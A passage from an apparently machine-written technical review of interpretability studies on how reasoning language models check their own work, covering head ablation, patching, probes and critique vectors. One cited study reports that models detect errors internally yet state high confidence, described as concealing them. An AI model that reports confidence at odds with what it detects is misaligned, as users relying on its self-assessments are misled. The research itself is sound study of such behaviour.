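In a restoration test, researchers ablate the heads and then restore some of their activity. They need to choose which part to restore, because restoring all of it at the verdict would undo the ablation.

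For the three CountDown heads, they could average the outputs separately over correct and wrong attempts, using many puzzles with different targets. They could then give the heads one of these averages and see which verdict the model writes. The prediction depends on what the heads do:

| Attempt | Average output from | If the heads signal a match | If they add only a constant | If they fetch the target |
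|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct attempts | this | this | not |
| Correct | wrong attempts | not | this | not |
| Wrong | correct attempts | this | not | not |
| Wrong | wrong attempts | not | not | not |

The last column is based on the assumption that an average over many targets resembles no particular number, so a later comparison finds no match. In a real model, the verdict might change only some of the time, and the logit difference would be more informative than the verdict. The most informative result would be the model accepting a wrong attempt, because this would show that the heads' activity can substitute for an actual match.

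Researchers should also test each head with the other two removed, in case one of the three is unnecessary. Testing all eight combinations of the three heads on 300 puzzles takes 2,400 runs.

Failure rates would be more informative than whether checking fails completely. Lee and colleagues would have removed a third head even if removing the first two had stopped 299 of 300 validations. The published set could therefore include a head that makes almost no difference, although the other rankings suggest that all three contribute.

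### A checklist for the two main studies

The table applies these tests to the three CountDown heads and to Bertolazzi and colleagues' claim that consistency heads govern arithmetic error detection. "Not run" means the paper reports no such test.

| Test | Error it catches | Three CountDown heads | Arithmetic consistency heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole set | The model can check without it | Passed, for correct attempts | Not run |
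| Include cases with the opposite verdict | A shifted threshold | Not run | Not run |
| Compare with random heads | A generally fragile model | Inconclusive: average of five sets | Passed against one set |
| Match controls for layer, attention and output size | An effect that similar heads would share | Not run | Not run |
| Test unrelated abilities | General damage | Not run | Not run |
| Use new problems and formats | Heads that suit only the original sample | Not run | Partly: eight templates, none held out |
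| Repeat with another type of ablation | Damage from an unnatural value | Not run | Not run |
| Restore activity after ablation | Damage unrelated to the heads' signal | Not run | Not run: a patch scaled up about threefold instead |
| Leave each member in place in turn | Superfluous heads | Not run | Not run |
| Test completeness | Backups outside the set | Not run | Not run |

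## Evidence from free-form reasoning

In free-form reasoning, the model's verdict doesn't appear at a known position, as it does in CountDown and the word-problem templates. Researchers also have no second run that matches the first token by token, and the model may judge the same attempt more than once.

### Working without a fixed format

The simplest way to get a verdict at a known position is to ask the model for one. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) cuts off a written solution after one step and asks the model whether that step is CORRECT or INCORRECT. This gives two labels to compare, but as in the templates, the model is judging supplied text on request.

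Another approach is to find the positions where reasoning tends to go wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave models seven tasks that repeat a simple operation many times. They sorted each task's errors into about five to ten types, and one or two types accounted for most of the errors. When Qwen2.5-7B had to follow 50 actions, for example, 78.6% of its errors came from recalling the wrong name. Each type of error occurs at a recognisable token, where researchers can compare correct and wrong predictions. This could also work for failed checks, but researchers would first have to label them.

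Alignment matters because activation patching copies a state between two positions that are assumed to correspond. In two free-form solutions to the same problem, the 40th token may be a digit in one and "because" in the other. Copying the state from one to the other would replace all its information about the current sentence, along with any signal of correctness.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* avoids this problem by using a fixed phrase, "The answer is", which the model writes both with and without reasoning. Each patch takes a head's output at one token of the reasoning and inserts it just after that phrase in the run without reasoning. Du and colleagues pair a correct and a faulty solution to the same problem and replace activations only within the step under evaluation, for example at its last token or around the first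 token where the solutions diverge. A third option, averaging activations over many tokens, needs no alignment but loses all information about position.

Repeated checking is the hardest problem, as when the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait" and recovered. Du and colleagues avoid it by scoring the verdict immediately, before the model can reconsider. Researchers can also keep components off for the whole solution, but this risks disrupting more than verification.

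A model may correct itself even after its reasoning has ended. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of four models' reasoning and let the models continue. On school-level word problems, three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (smaller models trained on R1's output) reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6%. Detecting this pattern requires checking both the reasoning and the final answer.

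### Interventions on the checks themselves

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* comes closest to testing self-verification in free-form reasoning. It studies gpt-oss 20b and 120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. Both models solve about 95% of the puzzles at high reasoning effort. The paper identifies six patterns of reasoning, including systematic search and looking for analogies, and then focuses on episodes of human-like strategic problem solving.

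In these episodes, the researchers corrected checks that the model had got wrong and corrupted checks that it had got right. Both changes affected the accuracy of the final answer. This method improves on counting reflective words because it shows that later steps depend on the check, but it does not identify which components produced the check.

The study used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given component. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A small set of experts had strong effects on verification, and the researchers could induce it by combining these experts' outputs.

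This result concerns the act of checking, in much larger models than the CountDown experiments used. But inducing checking is evidence that the experts can produce it, and doesn't establish that the model needs them. An intervention can also make a model check more often without making its verdicts more accurate. Tower of Hanoi prompts include the puzzle's rules, so the result may not extend to checks that rely on general knowledge.

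Du and colleagues tested whether the routers carry the verdict. Their nine mixture-of-experts models include both gpt-oss models, and their material is 290 pairs of solutions, one correct and one with its first error at the step under evaluation. They measured a margin M, the average log probability per token of INCORRECT minus that of CORRECT, and replaced activations in one solution with activations from another. Two quantities summarise the effects:

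```
T = ½ × (rise in M when a correct step gets activations from a wrong one
         + fall in M when a wrong step gets activations from a correct one)

D = M with activations from a wrong step
    − M with activations from a correct step   (same text both times)
```

For D, both sets of activations come from a different problem. The distinction matters because T can be large even when the activations carry no information about correctness. Suppose M is −2 for a correct step and 2 for a wrong one. These are two invented interventions:

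| Intervention | M, correct step after swap | M, wrong step after swap | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes out any judgement | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfers the other step's correctness | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Wiping out the judgement moves both margins towards the other step's label, so T is positive. Only D shows that it made no difference whether the new activations came from a correct or a wrong step.

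The results for the routers were much like those in the first row. The study has probes on the router scores for eight of the nine models, and these separated correct from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. Replacing the scores in every layer gave a positive T in all nine models, but D was clearly above zero only in GPT-OSS-20B, where it was 0.07. Random changes of the same size had less effect, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain T.

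Counting changed verdicts would have been misleading here. Swapping the router scores within a pair changed 6% to 23% of verdicts, depending on the model, while random changes to the scores changed 3% to 11%. Using scores from an unrelated problem changed even more, 7% to 35%. A researcher who compared the paired swap only with random changes might have concluded that routing determines the verdict.

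This does not conflict with the Tower of Hanoi result, because a router decides which experts run, but the experts' outputs may carry the judgement. In GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the expert outputs at one layer gave a small positive D of 0.04, while replacing the router scores gave a D indistinguishable from zero, whether in one layer or all of them. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, so this explanation does not fit both models.

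The main weakness of the test is that the intact models judged only 57% to 79% of the steps correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Du and colleagues also replaced whole sets of router scores or outputs, so their results do not identify individual experts.

### Whether hidden error signals have any effect

Two papers seem to reach different conclusions about whether a model uses the information its hidden states contain about its mistakes. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues decoded the correctness of intermediate answers from hidden states and used this signal to stop the model's reasoning early. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) decoded a similar signal but concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal".

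The two claims are compatible. Early stopping shows that an outside program can use the signal, but not that the model's own computation depends on it. Yuan and colleagues instead ask whether changing the signal would improve the model's reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of nine models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to predict whether a finished solution had the wrong answer. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.956 on new problems. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). They infer that models detect their errors internally but conceal them.

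Part of this signal may reflect how hard the problem is, though. A model is more likely to fail on a hard problem, so a probe that recognised hard problems could predict errors without detecting any. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The difference between their probe scores, measured in standard deviations, was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this can be converted to an AUROC:

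```
AUROC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.55 / 1.41) ≈ 0.65
```

Here Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. The probe still detects something about the individual solution, but far less than one would expect from 0.956. The same conversion gives 0.54 to 0.69 for the four models in this comparison, with each value based on only 13 to 24 problems.

If the probe mostly measures difficulty, that would also explain why it helped little in choosing among solutions to the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues generated 12 solutions per problem and selected the one with the lowest error score, Qwen2.5-3B reached 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for a majority vote.

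The claim that the signal isn't causal rests mainly on steering and patching. For steering, Yuan and colleagues subtracted the probe's error direction w, scaled to length 1, from the state h:

```
h' = h − α (h · w) w,   so   h' · w = (1 − α)(h · w)
```

Setting α = 1 removes the component along w, and setting α = 2 reverses it, so a value of 3 becomes −3 and vice versa. If wrong solutions have positive values and correct ones negative values, any α above 1 pushes correct solutions towards error. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points and fell by at most 6, but a method that helps some solutions and harms others could change average accuracy only slightly even if the signal mattered.

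For patching, they used problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and transferred hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. They also tried subtracting the error direction on these problems. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with states from a correct solution | 0.35 | 0.33 |
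| Blend in 30% of those states | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend in 50% of those states | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues treat the fall from 0.65 to zero as the strongest evidence that the signal has no causal role. But we should expect the same fall from mixing states between solutions that don't align. The donor state encodes a different sentence with different numbers, and a half-and-half blend may not correspond to any text. Full replacement did less damage than the 50% blend in both models, although it transfers more of whatever signal the correct solution contains. This suggests that the incompatible mixture damaged the output, in which case the test provides no evidence about the error signal.

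Subtracting the error direction is more selective, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. This does not fit the statement that the interventions failed, but it isn't good evidence of an effect. All the 7B figures are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so the improvement would be from five correct answers to seven.

A more basic problem is that Yuan and colleagues measured whether the model reached the right answer, not whether it judged its work correctly. A signal could determine the verdict "this step is wrong" without helping the model find the right step. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. But a nurse can still act on a thermometer reading, and the question for self-verification is whether the model acts on its error signal.

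If the model uses the signal, removing it should make the model less likely to detect its mistakes, so subtracting the error direction could reduce accuracy. An increase in accuracy would instead support the hypothesis that the direction contributes to the errors. A better test would be to add the error direction during correct solutions and subtract it during wrong ones, then measure the model's verdict or stated confidence.

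An experiment by Du and colleagues comes close to this. They replaced the residual-stream state at the last token of a step, in one layer, with a state from another problem. In eight of nine models, a state from a wrong step made the model favour INCORRECT more than a state from a correct step did. In Qwen3-30B, D was 0.73 when the receiving step was correct and 0.59 when it was wrong. In GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding values were 0.23 and 0.17.

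This is good evidence that the verdict is affected by something in the hidden state that differs between correct and wrong steps, though it may not be correctness itself. Du and colleagues tested whether a measure of the wording could explain the effect. Six of the eight models they could test passed, but in one of them, OLMoE, much of the effect was associated with surface content. The models also judged steps supplied to them, so the result doesn't show that a model uses the signal unprompted while it reasons.

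Phan and colleagues also argue for a causal role. They recorded the models' activations during the final answer for 1,000 problems, once after sound reasoning and once after reasoning with an inserted error. They kept the cases where both answers were right and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. The logit lens decodes it to words such as "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" in a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model.

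They report that adding the vector made the models better at identifying mistakes and subtracting it made them worse. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they measured error detection and not just final accuracy. However, because the test was made up mostly of faulty solutions, a lower threshold for flagging errors could produce the same improvement.

It is also unclear whether the vector represents error detection. The two sets of runs differ both in whether the reasoning contained an error and in whether the final answer contradicted the reasoning. A model that simply recalculated 3 + 4 while writing its answer could recover without detecting that the earlier sum was wrong. Recovery persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the original question, but a model could still recalculate from the numbers in the faulty reasoning. They also found that recovered and unrecovered cases had different internal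 states, which suggests that the vector isn't just a trace of corrupted text, but recalculation could produce that difference too.

The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often. Phan and colleagues report that at most 1.9% of all unaltered runs combined wrong reasoning with a right answer. But most unaltered runs contained no wrong reasoning. Of the runs with wrong reasoning, up to about 11% still ended in a right answer. That is well below the rate for inserted errors in the R1 models, probably in part because the inserted errors were in simple sums that the models could do, whereas models tend to make their own mistakes where they have difficulty.

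### Experiments that measure final answers

Several studies intervene on attention heads during free-form reasoning but measure only the final answer. They can identify heads that matter for solving problems, but checking is only one part of that.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for heads that become active when a model learns to reason. They used a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between two activations, so that it depends less on the gradient at any one point. They contrasted the openings of reasoning traces, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the openings of ordinary answers. They called a head emergent if it was in the reasoning model's circuit but not in the original model's. This contrast may well pick out heads that produce the conversational style of a reasoning trace, whether or not they help with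 the reasoning.

They then set about five to ten heads to zero in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, a set of difficult science questions (GPQA) and another mathematics competition (AMC):

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
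| 1.5B | emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | heads from the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | heads from the original model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | heads from a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

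In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing the trivia heads did far more damage. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem and the larger model's rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four. With so few problems, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. These results are weak evidence that the emergent heads are necessary for reasoning, and they don't measure checking.

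The study's comparison of training methods is more relevant to the CountDown results. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on written solutions, many new heads joined its circuit and most stayed there. During reinforcement learning, few heads joined and the set kept changing. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning concentrates checking in a few heads, but the heads in this circuit may not be involved in checking at all.

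Li and colleagues found heads whose removal can correct an error. At a token where the model was about to make a mistake, they zeroed individual heads and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. Some heads had been strengthening the wrong prediction and suppressing the right one, and the model often gave the right token without them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.

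They turned this into a method that detects uncertain predictions and then uses a small trained network to choose which head to remove. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the seven tasks by 6.8 percentage points. When an oracle supplied the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the errors, and the model's uncertainty about the next token only partly indicates where they are.

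These heads contribute to mistakes, and removing them prevents a mistake before the model writes it, which is different from recognising one afterwards. Li and colleagues' results also show why a head's strong effect on the output doesn't mean that it detects correctness. In one task, six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing correct answers were also among the top ten for wrong answers.

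Researchers tried sequential activation patching on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, using simple word problems. The model wasn't trained as a reasoning model, but it reasons when the prompt contains a worked example. Inserting one head's output at a time from the run with reasoning into the run without it barely moved the model's predictions towards those it made after reasoning. So the researchers grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, selected the most influential heads for each group, and inserted all the selected outputs together, which did move the predictions in that direction.

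Outputs from a different question had a weaker but still noticeable effect, while random activations did not have the same effect. The heads therefore seem to carry both a general effect of having reasoned and information about the specific problem. But the reasoning often contains the answer, so a head that merely copied the answer would also do well in this test. The test measures the final answer and does not distinguish checking from calculation.

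An informal experiment on "receiver heads" has a similar limitation. These heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences that later reasoning depends on. A researcher removed 20 of them from distilled R1 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and estimated each sentence's importance by resampling the reasoning without it and comparing the final answers. Removing the receiver heads made planning sentences more important and calculation sentences less important. Removing 20 random heads instead lowered the importance of nearly every kind of sentence.

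The experiment used one mathematics problem, 12 sampled continuations and one random set of heads, so the pattern could easily be specific to that problem. The labels also did not reliably separate planning from checking. Some of the sentences labelled "planning" whose importance rose most contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", which may mark the start of a check.

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the connection between reasoning and answer in three distilled R1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. As the model writes its answer, certain heads in the middle layers attend to the reasoning in order from start to finish, and their attention often stops near "wait" or "alternatively". The researchers suggest that these words mark where one solution ends and verification or another solution begins. They also changed the answer by patching activations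 at key reasoning tokens, which shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but the attention patterns alone can't show that the heads evaluate it.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced "wait", a reflective word that would be a convenient marker of checks in free-form text, through 120 model versions and found that its frequency depends heavily on training data. In OLMo-3, the word appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during initial training. Its frequency rose to 4.03 per thousand after a later stage that included reasoning traces. Thirteen of 14 models that had not used the word began using it after fine-tuning on such traces.

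Reinforcement learning could then make a model that already writes "wait" do so much more often. In OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand tokens. The model became more likely to write the word after inserted errors, but also after correct steps. A higher rate may therefore reflect a lower threshold for writing "wait" as well as better detection of errors.

This study measures wording rather than internal components, but it implies that heads that promote "wait" may partly reproduce a phrase from the training data. A search for such heads would also find nothing in models that check their work without the word. Using a language model to label revisions isn't a safe alternative, because Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can produce trends opposite to those in human labels.

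In *Oops, Wait*, a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 15.4% in correct ones. The model may have detected errors that it couldn't fix, or hard problems may have led to both more hesitation and more wrong answers. Showing that ablating a head changes the frequency of "wait" would not by itself distinguish these explanations.

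### How large the models are

Work on checking has reached models with 120 billion parameters, but with coarser interventions than in the small models. These are the largest models for each kind of intervention:

| What researchers change | Largest model | What they measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attention heads | 14B | Written verdict in a fixed format | Lee and colleagues |
| A direction in the residual stream | 32B | Detection of errors | Phan and colleagues |
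| Experts | 120B | Verification during free-form reasoning | *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* |
| Router scores, expert outputs and residual states | 120B | Requested verdict on a supplied step | Du and colleagues |

Both 120B entries refer to gpt-oss-120b. It uses only some of its experts for each token, so each verdict takes less computation than the model's total size suggests.

None of these studies measures how individual attention heads affect a model's own verdict when it checks its work unprompted. Researchers could test this by collecting free-form traces in which a model checks a result, and marking the first token where accepting and rejecting the result lead to different words. At that token, they could search for heads as they would in a fixed format, measuring the model's preference between the two continuations. They could then turn those heads off and let the model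 continue, to see whether it notices the error later. Where the reasoning ends without a verdict, they could measure the logit of the marker that ends it. *The Termination Circuit* reports that in Qwen3-1.7B this logit depends on a few late MLP layers.
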